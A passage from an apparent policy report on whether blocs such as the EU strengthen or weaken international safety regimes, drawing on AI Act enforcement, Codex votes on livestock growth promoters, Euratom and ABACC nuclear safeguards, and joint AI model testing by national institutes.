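National authorities are less well established. Each member state had to name its authorities and a single contact point by 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, found that the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 contact points in March 2026. Lawmakers cited the late start as one reason for postponing most duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028. The authorities also differ in form. Cyprus gave every role to one commissioner, while Finland divided the work among several existing bodies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A foreign regulator that wants to warn about a system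 might have to work out which of several offices to contact.

The Commission can act against a government that names no authority at all. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* mentions formal infringement proceedings, but these are slow. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) reports that the Commission opened proceedings that month against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for failing to name all their authorities under the EU's deforestation law, which they were due to do by December 2023. The four governments now have two months to reply, after which the Commission may send a further warning before going to court.

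### A warning that nobody acts on

Suppose it is 2028, the AI Convention is in force and the UK is a party. A company sells Ireland's grid operator an AI system that decides which power lines to disconnect when the network is overloaded. Northern Ireland shares an electricity market with the Republic. British engineers discover that the system sometimes disconnects healthy lines, which could cut power to hospitals in Belfast. They send the evidence to the responsible Irish authority, which does nothing.

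Under EU law, the authority is probably already at fault. The European Commission's *Article 79* reproduces the rule that an authority with "sufficient reason" to consider a system a risk must evaluate it. If the system breaks the AI Act, the authority must order the company to correct or withdraw it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't comply, the authority must restrict the system itself and notify the Commission and the other member states.

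All of these later steps depend on the evaluation. The other countries have three months to object to a national restriction, and the Commission can then review it under a procedure in Springlex's *Article 81 Union safeguard procedure* (2024). Both checks start only when an authority has acted, perhaps too harshly, and not when it has done nothing. The rule that obliges the authority to evaluate a system sets no deadline.

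The AI Office could not take over, because national authorities supervise systems that protect the electricity supply, even when the company built the underlying model itself. It could pursue the developer of a general-purpose model if the fault lay there, but here the fault lies in the company's own software. A German authority could evaluate the system only if the company also sold it in Germany. If nobody opposed a German restriction, the other member states would have to restrict the system too. The Commission could offer to investigate jointly with the Irish authority or start infringement proceedings. In an emergency it could ask the Court of Justice for an interim order, but even that would take weeks or months. In 2021 the Court fined Poland €500,000 a day for ignoring such an order to stop mining coal at Turów, near the Czech border.

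The UK would have to complain to the EU, since Ireland is not a party to the Convention. It could argue that the Irish authority's failure counts as the EU's own conduct, as in the WTO cases, but the EU might dispute this outside trade. Or it could argue that the EU itself had failed, because the Convention requires each party to have effective ways of overseeing compliance. The second argument is stronger because it works whoever employs the Irish officials. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea reasoned similarly when it held that the EU had to make sure its members' vessels obeyed the rules.

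The EU's best reply would be that it has a law, authorities and a procedure for governments that neglect them, and that one mistake in Dublin doesn't make the whole system ineffective. That would probably be a good defence in the first few weeks, but a weaker one if the UK had also sent its evidence to Brussels and the Commission had let months pass. The UK should therefore warn the Commission and the Irish authority on the same day.

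Winning the argument might not achieve much, because the Convention provides no court and the UK would have to negotiate. It could not raise tariffs, as the US did over Airbus, unless it had some other legal ground. General international law allows an injured party to suspend some of its own obligations in response, but not those protecting fundamental human rights, which leaves little in this Convention to suspend. Both countries are subject to the European Court of Human Rights, so the UK could bring a separate case against Ireland there, but a judgment would take years. Informal talks with the Irish government would probably achieve more than any of these options.

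### Naming the responsible side in advance

A future AI treaty with stricter duties would need a quicker way to decide who is responsible. The EU's 2016 trade agreement with Canada contains a useful model in its investment chapter, which has not fully taken effect. An investor with a complaint asks the EU whether the EU or a member state will defend the case. If the EU does not reply within 50 days, the member state defends the case when only its own measures are at issue, and otherwise the EU does.

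An AI treaty could use the same method with a much shorter deadline, perhaps five working days for a system that threatens lives. It should also copy the law of the sea rule that makes a bloc and its member states both liable if they give no answer or contradictory ones, although that would require the member states to accept some obligations themselves. If only the EU joined the treaty, only the EU would be liable.

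Neither rule would make the Irish authority inspect the system. The EU would have to change its own law to do that. Since July 2026, a national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision has been able to ask the office to act, and the office has to say within four months whether it will. The EU could amend the AI Act to give the Commission the same right to a reply from national authorities, and the power to evaluate a system itself if it doesn't get one. National governments would probably resist, especially over power grids, which many of them regard as a matter of national security.

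## Does bloc membership speed or weaken safety standards?

One EU law applies the rule that the Irish authority neglected in that example to all 27 EU countries. Spreading a rule among its own members is the simplest thing a bloc can do for safety. A bloc can also delay, change or refuse to apply the standards that the rest of the world is trying to agree on. Arguments about membership often conflate these effects, but a bloc can spread rules quickly among its members and still hinder international standards.

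Codex, the food standards body that FAO and WHO run jointly, has a long record on both the speed and the strength of safety standards. Its members have repeatedly voted on subjects where the EU already had its own law.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Codex standards are not binding, but the EU often turns them into law. In 1995 a British minister told Parliament that the Community took Codex limits on drug residues into account when it set its own, which then applied in every member state (Hansard, 1995). For pesticides, the EU normally raises its limit to match a new, higher Codex limit unless it has objected to it. Codex members adopted more than 270 pesticide limits at one session in 2012, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). One EU regulation can quickly bring a batch like that into force in 27 countries, but the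 change often makes the European rule looser.

WTO law gives Codex standards more weight. Under the WTO's 1994 agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, panels presume that a national rule is lawful if it conforms to a Codex standard. A government may set a stricter rule, but it must support that rule with a risk assessment if another WTO member complains.

Suppose Codex members agree that beef may contain up to 10 micrograms of a drug per kilogram. A country that allows 10 is safe from complaints, but one that allows none has to show why 10 is too much, and the exporter can point to the experts behind the Codex limit. A WTO representative told Codex members that governments stricter than a Codex text "could be called upon to justify the deviations if challenged", according to a Codex Alimentarius Commission report, and added that governments might have to justify their rules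 even where no Codex text existed. So governments may need evidence with or without a Codex standard, but a standard gives the other side a strong argument that the evidence is poor.

### Ten years to get a seat

The European Community wanted to join Codex mainly because of this link with trade law. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 17 November 2003* (2003) cites the "increased legal relevance" that Codex standards had gained since 1994. National governments had authorised the Commission to negotiate entry almost ten years earlier, on 21 December 1993.

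Europe caused some of the delay. In mid-1995 the Community had made only a preliminary request, and Codex members were still waiting to hear which subjects it had competence over. The Commission and the member governments then had to settle who would speak and who would vote. Other countries caused the rest. After the 2001 committee debate over "one nation, one vote", the full Codex session that July could not vote on the rule change because too few members were present. This comes from a paper by the UK's Food Standards Agency, which the University of Reading (2002) reproduces.

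The agency supported the application without much enthusiasm, pointing out that the EU's treaties obliged the UK to do so. It wrote that under the existing system Europe had "16 powerful and influential voices" in Codex (the 15 governments and the Commission), and that Britain could act as a link between the Community and countries such as the US. It also feared that if Codex members rejected the proposed terms, the governments might end up accepting membership without any voice of their own.

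Codex members changed their rules on 30 June 2003, and the Council of the EU approved the EU's accession that November. The terms let member states keep speaking in support of the common position. They also included a simpler version of FAO's lists of who would speak and vote on each item. For two years, the EU was to give Codex a list before each meeting. After that, a single general declaration would apply unless another member asked for details, much as the Commission later proposed for FAO.

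### Eight votes on growth promoters

Codex members normally decide by consensus. They have found this hardest with growth promoters, drugs that make animals put on muscle or give more milk. The US and other meat exporters allow several of these drugs, and the EU bans them.

Draft standards go through eight steps, with provisional adoption at step 5 and final adoption at step 8. The table gives the main votes in the order for, against and abstaining.

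| Year | Proposal | Votes | EU side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Postpone limits for five growth hormones | 28–31–5 | In favour | Rejected |
| 1995 | Adopt those limits | 33–29–7 | Against | Adopted |
| 1995 | Postpone limits for bovine somatotropin (BST) | 33–31–6 | In favour, except the UK | Postponed |
| 2012 | Adopt limits for ractopamine | 69–67–7 | Against | Adopted |
| 2022 | Move limits for zilpaterol to step 5 | 87 in favour | Against | Moved |
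| 2022 | Skip the remaining steps for zilpaterol | 84 in favour, 87 needed | Against | Rejected |
| 2023 | Move zilpaterol to step 8 | 86–51–11 | Against | Moved |
| 2023 | Adopt the zilpaterol limits | 88–49–11 | Against | Adopted |

In 1995 the Community was only an observer at Codex. Spain, speaking for the member states, proposed waiting for a scientific conference the Community was holding later that year. When that proposal failed, the US asked for a secret ballot on the hormone limits themselves. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report of the session, the Community's observer protested that secrecy contradicted Codex members' promise of transparency, and warned that the Community might rethink its part in Codex. The Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and Spain immediately dissociated themselves from the warning, and the UK from the whole statement.

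The same report lists how each country voted on the two proposals to postpone, and those votes show that membership would not have changed either result. All 14 EU states that voted on the hormones voted to postpone, and they lost anyway. On BST, a hormone that raises milk yields, 14 EU states voted to postpone and the UK voted against them. If the Community had cast all 15 votes to postpone, the proposal would have passed by 34 to 30 instead of 33 to 31, and the record would not have shown the UK's dissent.

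In early 1996 EU agriculture ministers decided to keep the hormone ban and tighten its enforcement, and Britain alone opposed them. According to The Independent, its minister cited a panel of independent scientists who had just found the five hormones safe under prescribed conditions. Since 2003, a government in Britain's position has had to make that argument in Brussels without repeating it in Codex, which is the loss of variety that the US complained about in the 2001 Codex debate.

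By 2012 the EU was a member. The ractopamine limits had waited at step 8 for two years when Ghana asked for a vote. This time the EU requested the secret ballot, which members approved by 92 to 41. They then voted 68 to 64 to proceed to a vote on adoption, and 69 to 67 to adopt the limits. The opponents included China, India and Russia, according to the Council of the European Union's *Ractopamine* (2012).

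The two sides disagreed about the science and about how much it should count. A joint FAO and WHO expert committee had found the limits safe, but the EU's own food safety agency had concluded in 2009 that the data were insufficient to set any limit. The American Institute in Taiwan (2012), which represents the US in Taipei, argued that the EU sought a scientific reason only after a Codex committee dismissed its legal argument. The timing partly supports this, because the EU's ban dates from 1996, 13 years before its agency's opinion. But the agency's doubts were public well before the vote, and they could be valid even if the EU raised them late.

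The EU also tried to keep zilpaterol, a similar drug for cattle, from reaching the expert committee. It argued in 2012 that an assessment would waste money because the EU would block consensus afterwards. FAO's legal counsel advised that the drug met the usual criteria, and members listed it for assessment. The EU's attempt to prevent the assessment seems to me the least defensible thing it did in the dispute, and an AI safety body should bar members from trying to block assessments this way.

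Ractopamine had needed only a simple majority. In November 2022, 87 members voted to move zilpaterol to step 5, and its supporters then tried to go straight to final adoption. That required a two-thirds vote to suspend the normal procedure, and they fell three votes short. The EU's vote counted as 27, according to Agri-Pulse, an American farming news service. If two thirds came to 87, members cast about 130 votes and 44 were enough to block, so the EU supplied well over half of the blocking minority. If the EU had held only one vote, the motion would have passed. But the 27 governments would almost certainly have voted the same way separately, because EU law binds all of them to the ban.

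A year later a simple majority was enough, and the limits passed by 88 to 49. Before the vote the UK, which had left the EU by then, proposed a footnote saying that trade in such meat should depend on agreement between the countries concerned. China and several others supported it. FAO and WHO lawyers advised against such footnotes, and some members feared "second class standards", according to Leprêtre (2024), a food regulation specialist. The proposal came late and failed, but in 2002 the Food Standards Agency had hoped Britain could offer this sort of mediation.

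### Outvoted, with the ban intact

The EU side won two of the eight votes, and both victories were delays. It opposed zilpaterol for more than ten years without getting the proposed limits lowered, and members adopted the figures that the expert committee had recommended. So the EU delayed the global standard but did not make it stricter or looser.

Delay helped the EU somewhat. Codex members put off limits for BST in 1995, and another meeting failed to agree on them in 1999. The Irish Times' *Cattle growth hormone ban likely to continue* judged that the 1999 failure would make it much easier for the EU to renew its ban, and ministers made the ban permanent that December. The limits were still at step 8 of the Codex procedure in 2012.

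The delay hurt other countries. In the 2023 debate, several developing countries that did not permit zilpaterol still wanted a limit for it, because their inspectors needed a figure to check imported meat against. Leprêtre reports that others hoped to use the drug in their own farming. Europe's stand in favour of food safety had probably made food control harder for the countries that wanted the limit for inspections.

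The EU kept its own rules after every defeat. After the 2023 Codex vote, it announced that it would not accept meat from animals given growth-promoting drugs, according to Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023). Keeping separate rules can be costly. In 1996 the US and Canada challenged the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef at the WTO. Two years later the Appellate Body held that the EU could be stricter than Codex and that the complainants had to make the initial case, but it found that the EU's studies did not support the ban. In 1999 arbitrators let the US restrict about $117 million of European trade a year, and Canada about C$11 million. The EU kept the ban, and in 2009 it settled with the US by opening a duty-free quota for beef from cattle raised without hormones.

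Those sums were small for an economy of the EU's size. Taiwan had less room to resist. After years of American pressure, its legislature opened the way for beef containing ractopamine within weeks of the 2012 Codex vote, and the government allowed pork containing it from January 2021. A single EU state with its own ban might well have given in too. For countries that want stricter rules than the world standard, the bloc's size is probably its greatest benefit.

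The ractopamine defeat also led EU governments to seek changes to the voting rules. The Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), a set of draft conclusions, suggested dropping work early if consensus looked impossible, or suspending a finished draft until everyone agreed. Some governments wanted any vote to require a large majority. They argued, fairly, that a standard adopted by a two-vote margin has little credibility. China made a similar complaint in 2023, and the US, which won in 2012, also wanted voting to remain a rare exception. But each of the proposed changes would have made it easier for a member with 27 votes to block a standard.

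An AI safety body could reduce the problem by separating assessments from decisions about limits. Its experts would publish their findings on a model or test method whether or not members later agreed on a limit. Countries that can't run their own tests could use the findings immediately, and the EU or any other member could still reject the limit.

### Does one voice get better results?

Governments often justify a common seat by saying that a bloc achieves more when it speaks with one voice. *Speaking with a Single Voice* (Conceição-Heldt and Meunier, 2014) examined this claim through case studies of the EU, from trade to foreign policy. It found that unity sometimes made the EU more effective, sometimes made no difference and sometimes did harm, depending partly on factors such as the subject and the strength of the other parties.

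In a separate article, Conceição-Heldt compared two trade negotiations and concluded that a united EU could do very well if it also had much more bargaining power than the other side, but that unity alone was not enough.

This fits the Codex record quite well. EU governments were united on ractopamine and zilpaterol but lost both votes, because Codex votes aren't weighted by market size. The same governments did better against the US over hormones, where market size was most of their bargaining power.

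*Regional Actors in Multilateral Negotiations*, by Diana Panke, Stefan Lang and Anke Wiedemann, uses statistical analysis of more than 500 international negotiations and three detailed cases to explain why some regional groups speak up more and succeed more often than others, according to ECPR's publisher's notice, *A major new contribution to the emerging field of comparative regionalism*. Groups differ a great deal in how active they are, and active groups are more likely to succeed. A group can be active without being a member itself, since member governments often speak for their regional group even in security organisations that admit only states.

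These studies compare groups or examine whether the EU got what it wanted. Neither approach measures whether the resulting standard protected people, which is an important limit for anyone designing an AI body. Judged by the EU's own goals, the 30-year delay to BST limits would count as a European success. Jagdhuber and Kaunert (2017), in *One mandate, many voices*, also argued for judging the EU issue by issue rather than by its overall unity. This seems sensible for AI, since the EU could be united on developers' duties and silent on national security at the same meeting.

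### One law in 27 countries

The EU's AI Act shows how fast a rule can spread across a bloc once it exists. Its bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in all 27 countries on 2 February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models followed on 2 August. By comparison, the AI Convention opened for signature a month after the act came into force, and by late 2026 only the EU had ratified it. Writing the act was slower, as it came into force more than three years after the Commission proposed it in April 2021.

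EU rules can also spread to countries that had no part in making them. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. She argued that companies apply an EU rule worldwide when the European market is too large to abandon, the EU can enforce the rule, the rule is stricter than others, the people it protects cannot easily move elsewhere, and making a separate version for Europe costs more than making one version for everybody.

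Meat production shows why the cost of making separate versions matters. American producers raise a separate supply of hormone-free cattle for Europe, so the EU's hormone ban has not changed how they raise most of their herds. But keeping a separate supply of pigs raised without the drug ractopamine stopped being worthwhile. In 2019 JBS and Tyson, two of the largest pork companies in the US, announced that they would stop using pigs fed the drug, mainly so they could sell to China, which, like the EU, bans it.

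A developer that tests a large AI model for safety, for example to see whether it helps people make biological weapons, has little reason to repeat the test for each market, and any safeguards it adds are likely to reach all of them. Labels on AI-generated images are different, because a company can switch them on for European users alone. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, made a similar distinction in 2022. He expected EU rules to have a strong worldwide effect on AI inside products that companies sell across borders, and a weak one on software that they adapt for each customer.

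Marco Almada and Anca Radu argued in 2024 that because the AI Act regulates AI largely as a product, its spread could promote narrower protection of fundamental rights than the EU otherwise supports.

Companies can also hold products back. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-processing models in the EU because of uncertainty over European rules. A year later it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. The act also gives the EU less control over models that an American company uses only internally, where some of the most serious risks could arise.

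The Brussels effect does not depend on the EU being a member of any institution, so it is a weak argument for bloc membership. It might even make the EU a more difficult member, since the EU would have less reason to compromise if it expected companies to follow its rules anyway. But the effect gives other countries a reason to want the EU as a member, because they would hear about its rules earlier and might get them changed while they were still drafts.

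### Late standards and postponed duties

The AI Act uses a mechanism much like the one in WTO food law. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, are quite general. Technical standards supply the detail, and authorities presume that a system complies if it follows a European standard that the Commission has accepted for this purpose.

In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the first draft to reach public consultation, on quality management, did so only in October 2025. Committees of experts write the standards by consensus, much as Codex committees do, and many members work for companies and take part in their spare time. The committees also had to turn aims such as protecting fundamental rights into requirements an engineer could check.

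In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, largely because the standards were not ready. Parliament and the governments agreed in 2026. Duties for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and duties for AI inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The amending regulation took effect six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

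The postponement reached 27 countries as quickly as the original law had. If each country had written its own AI law, some would have acted later than the EU and others earlier. Denmark, for instance, passed the national legislation the act requires in May 2025, before any other member state. It probably could not have imposed the high-risk duties on companies by itself in August 2026, because the act sets common dates for the whole market.

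The case for waiting was reasonable. Without standards, a company must guess what an authority will accept as compliance, and small companies are least able to bear the cost of a wrong guess. The postponement also left in place the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to an international body concerned with dangerous capabilities.

International standards could one day put pressure on EU standards. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base product rules on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. In 2023, the International Organization for Standardization and a partner body published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. European standards writers decided they needed their own text on quality management because 42001 focuses on an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act focuses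 on harm to the public.

A foreign maker of medical devices that already followed ISO/IEC 42001 could ask its government to challenge EU requirements that differ from it. The EU would reply that the international standard is inadequate, and it would have a good argument. It is less clear whether a government could bring such a challenge over an online chatbot, because the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers goods, and governments have not settled whether that includes this kind of software. Governments founding a Codex for AI would need to decide at the start whether its standards should count in trade disputes. The Codex record suggests that members fight much harder over standards that do.

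### Members that want stricter rules

A common rule also limits how far members can go beyond it, so that a company can sell the same system throughout the EU. The AI Act lets member states pass laws that better protect workers when employers use AI, and set stricter limits on police use of live face recognition in public places, but otherwise leaves them little room to go further.

The EU's treaties sometimes let a member state keep stricter standards than EU law sets. In the best-known case, Denmark limited nitrites in meat products more strictly than EU law did, and the Commission refused to approve the Danish limits in 1999. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal in 2003 because the Commission had not properly considered its own scientific committee's advice. The Commission has since let Denmark keep its limits.

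That exception would help much less with AI. Denmark was keeping a law it already had, and hardly any member state had AI safety laws before 2024. To introduce a stricter rule after the EU has legislated, a government must have new scientific evidence about the environment or the workplace and show that the problem is specific to its own country. A model that helps people write malicious software is equally dangerous in Finland and Portugal, so neither country could meet that test.

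The common rule can also be weaker than many members want. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of the largest models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The three have about 47% of the EU's population, over the 35% needed to block a law, but a blocking minority must also include at least four governments. The other governments and the Parliament kept binding duties in the AI Act, and all 27 governments approved the final text in February 2024. With one more ally, the three might have removed those duties from the law of every member state. Under separate national laws, Spain could have kept them whatever France decided.

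The EU has sometimes handled this kind of disagreement by letting members differ, as it eventually did over genetically modified crops. A similar clause in the AI Act could let a member state refuse a particular use of AI, such as automated decisions in its own courts or hospitals. The clause would do little about the models themselves, because a government can keep a crop out of its fields, but its residents could still use a model running in a data centre across the border.

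## Can a bloc take part in testing and inspection?

FAO, the WTO and Codex write rules and leave the checking to their members, but an AI safety institution might have to send its own inspectors into laboratories. The closest precedent is nuclear safeguards, the accounting and inspections that show whether anyone has moved uranium or plutonium from civil use into weapons. In most of the EU, the bloc's inspectors and the IAEA's have done this work side by side since 1977.

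### Two inspectorates in the same plants

The bloc's inspectors work for Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which six countries founded in 1957. It is legally separate from the EU, but the same 27 states belong to it and the Commission runs it. The Commission must verify that operators use civil nuclear material only as they have declared. Its inspectors have the right to access sites, records and staff at any time. If someone turns them away, the Commission can ask the president of the Court of Justice for an order, and the president has three days to decide. When delay would be dangerous, the Commission can order the inspection itself and seek approval afterwards. It can also punish operators, and in 1990 it put a German fuel factory in Lingen under outside administration for four months because the factory had sent undeclared uranium to the US.

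The Commission has no comparable powers over a national authority that neglects the AI Act. In the earlier example, such powers would have let it send its own inspectors to the Irish power grid within days. But Ozga (2001) found that governments negotiating the regional nuclear systems gave up useful controls to protect their sovereignty. For instance, Euratom's inspectors may not check material that a state needs for defence.

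The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, either individually or together with others. Euratom's members chose to accept them together. The terms are in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973), or INFCIRC/193. The original parties were seven states, Euratom and the IAEA, and other EU states without nuclear weapons have joined since.

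Euratom's member states without nuclear weapons accept inspections on their territory. Euratom keeps the accounts of nuclear material, gives the IAEA design information about each plant and reports when material moves. The IAEA verifies Euratom's findings and must take some measurements of its own. It then states how much material is unaccounted for in each area of a plant and how accurate that figure is. France, a Euratom member with nuclear weapons, has a separate agreement with the IAEA that lets it choose which civil sites to open to IAEA inspectors.

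A state that relies on a bloc's inspectors has to replace them if it leaves the bloc. When the UK left Euratom in 2020, it had to build up its own inspectorate for civil nuclear material and sign new agreements with the IAEA. An EU country that left would likewise need its own supervisor for general-purpose AI models.

### Can a bloc inspect itself?

In the 1960s, during negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet Union objected to letting Euratom check its own members. Most of those members were NATO allies, and the Soviet government was particularly worried about West Germany. The objection had some merit whatever the motive. An inspectorate that depends on the countries it inspects may overlook violations, and even an honest one cannot easily prove to outsiders that it has overlooked nothing.

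The 1973 agreement deals with this by requiring the IAEA to take its own measurements, while also considering how effective Euratom's system is. The IAEA kept to that principle when it later looked for savings. In June 1992 its director general, Hans Blix, told its board that members would probably accept a genuine partnership with Euratom but not a delegation of the IAEA's tasks. Japan demanded the same treatment as Euratom, and its 1977 agreement lets the IAEA verify the findings of a Japanese national system in much the same way. If an AI body gave weight to the EU's inspections, it could expect similar requests from any member with a competent testing institute.

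The objection that a bloc might favor its own companies would apply unevenly to the EU's AI Office. The office already examines American and Chinese developers as an outsider, but many EU governments would like a European company such as Mistral to succeed. An international AI body could therefore accept most of the office's results after light checks and rerun more of the tests on European models.

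American officials would probably worry more about European and international inspectors learning American companies' secrets. Under the nuclear agreement, if Euratom regards a plant's design as particularly sensitive, IAEA staff can study it on Euratom's premises, and Euratom need not hand over a copy. Euratom can also object to a particular inspector, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals hold up the work, the IAEA's board steps in. An AI agreement could let inspectors read a developer's unpublished test results in a secure room under the same conditions.

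### Doing the same job twice

For years the two inspectorates duplicated much of each other's work. At some plants IAEA inspectors watched Euratom's inspectors, and at others the two formed joint teams. *Safeguards in the European Union*, by Thorstensen and Chitumbo, who were both senior safeguards officials at the IAEA, describes the waste. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples for laboratory analysis in Euratom countries. Euratom probably took at least as many, though about half the combined total would have been enough. Each organisation was also developing its own video surveillance system.

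In April 1992 Blix and the European commissioner responsible for Euratom signed the New Partnership Approach. Its principle was "one job, one person", with quality checks so that both organisations could still draw their own conclusions. A single inspector from either side could carry out each quarterly visit to an ordinary reactor. The two inspectorates would share laboratories and instruments, and they reviewed surveillance recordings together in Luxembourg. Tamper-proof seals and devices that recorded a camera's location let the IAEA trust equipment that Euratom's staff had installed. The British government backed the change and promised to press for its full use, according to Hansard (1993).

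The table gives the IAEA's inspection effort before and after, in days of one inspector's work per year.

| Site | Before the partnership | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plant making mixed uranium and plutonium fuel | 650 | 330 |
| Second plant of the same kind | 410 | 290 |
| German uranium fuel plant | 450 | 65 |
| All sites under the agreement | About 3,000 | About 1,200 |

The partnership explains only part of the fall. Two large facilities had shut down in the meantime, and the first plant in the table was not fully operating. But the German plant shows how much of the work had been unnecessary. The IAEA moved some of the inspectors' time to the former Soviet states, where it probably did more good.

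Founders of an AI body should copy this partnership only in part. Weighing the same fuel rod twice adds little once both sides trust the scales, but testing the same AI model twice can add a great deal, because testers who prompt it differently or give it different tools may get quite different results. Repeating a test is also little burden on the developer if both teams can reach the model remotely. The AI Office and an international body should therefore run some tests separately. They could reduce paperwork by agreeing on one set of questions for developers, one reporting format and one procedure for gaining access.

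### Argentina and Brazil

A bloc can run an inspectorate without making law. Argentina and Brazil were nuclear rivals, and neither belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty when they founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991. The agency is based in Rio de Janeiro, and each government appoints two of the four members of its commission. ABACC borrows inspectors from the two countries' nuclear authorities and sends Argentines to inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilians to inspect Argentine ones.

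This arrangement answers the self-inspection objection in a way that Euratom does not, because each country has a strong interest in catching the other cheating. The IAEA still verifies the results. In December 1991 the two states, ABACC, and the IAEA signed an agreement that gives ABACC much the same role as Euratom has in Europe.

ABACC has far less enforcement power than Euratom. It cannot fine an operator or ask a court to order access to a site. If Brazil or Argentina seriously breaches their agreement, the other's main remedy is to suspend or end it. The system also depends on the two governments' willingness to cooperate with the IAEA. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant at Resende, saying it was protecting commercial secrets. Brazil and the IAEA eventually agreed on a method of inspection that left part of the equipment covered.

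ABACC shows that two rival countries with a few AI sites each could inspect one another without first creating common institutions. It is much less clear that its method would work for a large group. In a group of 27, each country would have only a weak interest in watching any particular other member, and most would have no AI developer of their own to offer for inspection in return.

### Setting the rules and licensing the plant

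Inspectors usually judge what they find against rules, so a bloc also has to know how far its power over those rules extends. The Court of Justice addressed this question in Case C-29/99, its 2002 judgment on Euratom's declaration of competence under the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety. The parties to that treaty report to one another on the safety of their power reactors and question each other's reports.

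When Euratom joined, the Council of the EU listed Euratom's powers as covering only radiation protection and some emergency planning. The governments saw reactor safety as their own responsibility. The Commission took the Council to court, and the judges held that Euratom also had powers over safety legislation and over the assessment, siting, design and operation of plants. Euratom's treaty lets it set health standards on radiation, and the judges held that protecting people from radiation could not be separated from the safety of its source.

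The judges accepted that Euratom has no power to license a reactor, although it may make rules on how states run their licensing systems. So Finland decides whether a reactor may operate, but Euratom can influence what Finland must examine first.

The Commission could similarly argue that the EU cannot protect consumers from a dangerous AI product without some say over how the developer tests the model inside it. The comparison is imperfect because the case depended on the wording of the Euratom treaty. But the division between general rules and individual decisions would be useful in an AI agreement, particularly for systems that national authorities supervise. The EU could agree on an international testing method, and each national authority would apply it to the systems in its own country.

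### The Network's joint tests

Governments have so far tested AI models together only as an experiment. The International Network, whose members include both the EU and France, held joint exercises in San Francisco in November 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. In the San Francisco exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so no government needed special access.

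The results of a third exercise came out in July 2025, when members met in Vancouver. The exercise covered agents, meaning AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human help. Some institutes examined whether agents leak sensitive information or assist fraud. Three members, including the AI Office, tested the agents' cybersecurity skills, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The members mainly wanted to improve their testing methods, and they found that small changes in a test's design can alter the results considerably.

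This is good evidence that a bloc's officials can do technical work alongside national institutes, but weak evidence about inspection, since nobody had to enter a company's premises, accept another member's findings or rule that a model was unsafe.

Members also agree on much of how testing should be done. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they think testers should state their objectives, report uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They have not agreed on what to withhold when publishing a method could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. The answer would determine how useful the Network could be in an emergency.

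Not all members see the Network as a neutral scientific body either. NIST is the US agency that hosts the American institute, and its *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists countering authoritarian influence and reflecting American values among the aims of US participation. It also says the institute will continue to advocate for US interests. The EU would be foolish to rely on the Network for information that the US regards as an advantage.

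### The AI Office and the national institutes

France's institute is called INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. The government announced it in early 2025 without creating a new legal body. INESIA links four existing organisations: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory, and a group of digital experts who advise regulators. The prime minister's defence and national security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it together.

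The AI Office supervises developers and can compel them to cooperate, while INESIA does research and advises the French government but has no regulatory role. Their work overlaps in testing. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models, and in 2025 the AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, including tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks. The AI Office could probably draw on French researchers in the same way. However, the AI Act does not oblige INESIA to share its own findings with the AI Office, and INESIA, which is under a defence secretariat, will sometimes have reasons not to.

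Germany has no seat in the Network, but its cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has dealt with developers directly. Politico (2026) reported in April that the BSI was in "active dialogue" with Anthropic about Mythos, a model whose cyber abilities had alarmed officials. The two were in contact a few weeks before Anthropic announced the model, although the BSI had not tested it directly. The EU's own cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would not tell Politico whether it had been in touch with the company. The AI Office was in dialogue with Anthropic under the EU's code of practice.

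By June Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos, but the two were still discussing how to make that access secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

One such episode gives Germany a reasonable case for its own seat in the Network, though it does not prove that national agencies are always faster. If France and Germany both had seats, the other members would struggle to explain why Spain or Poland should not. More European members would mainly add expertise, at least until the Network started to inspect or vote.

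An invitation from the company may not be enough. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* pointed out that a decision in Washington can stop a European agency from evaluating the most capable American models. In 2026 the Council of the European Union also complained that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who gets advanced AI tools for cybersecurity. The AI Office's legal powers would help little if the US government did not let a company export its model.

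### Where national security begins

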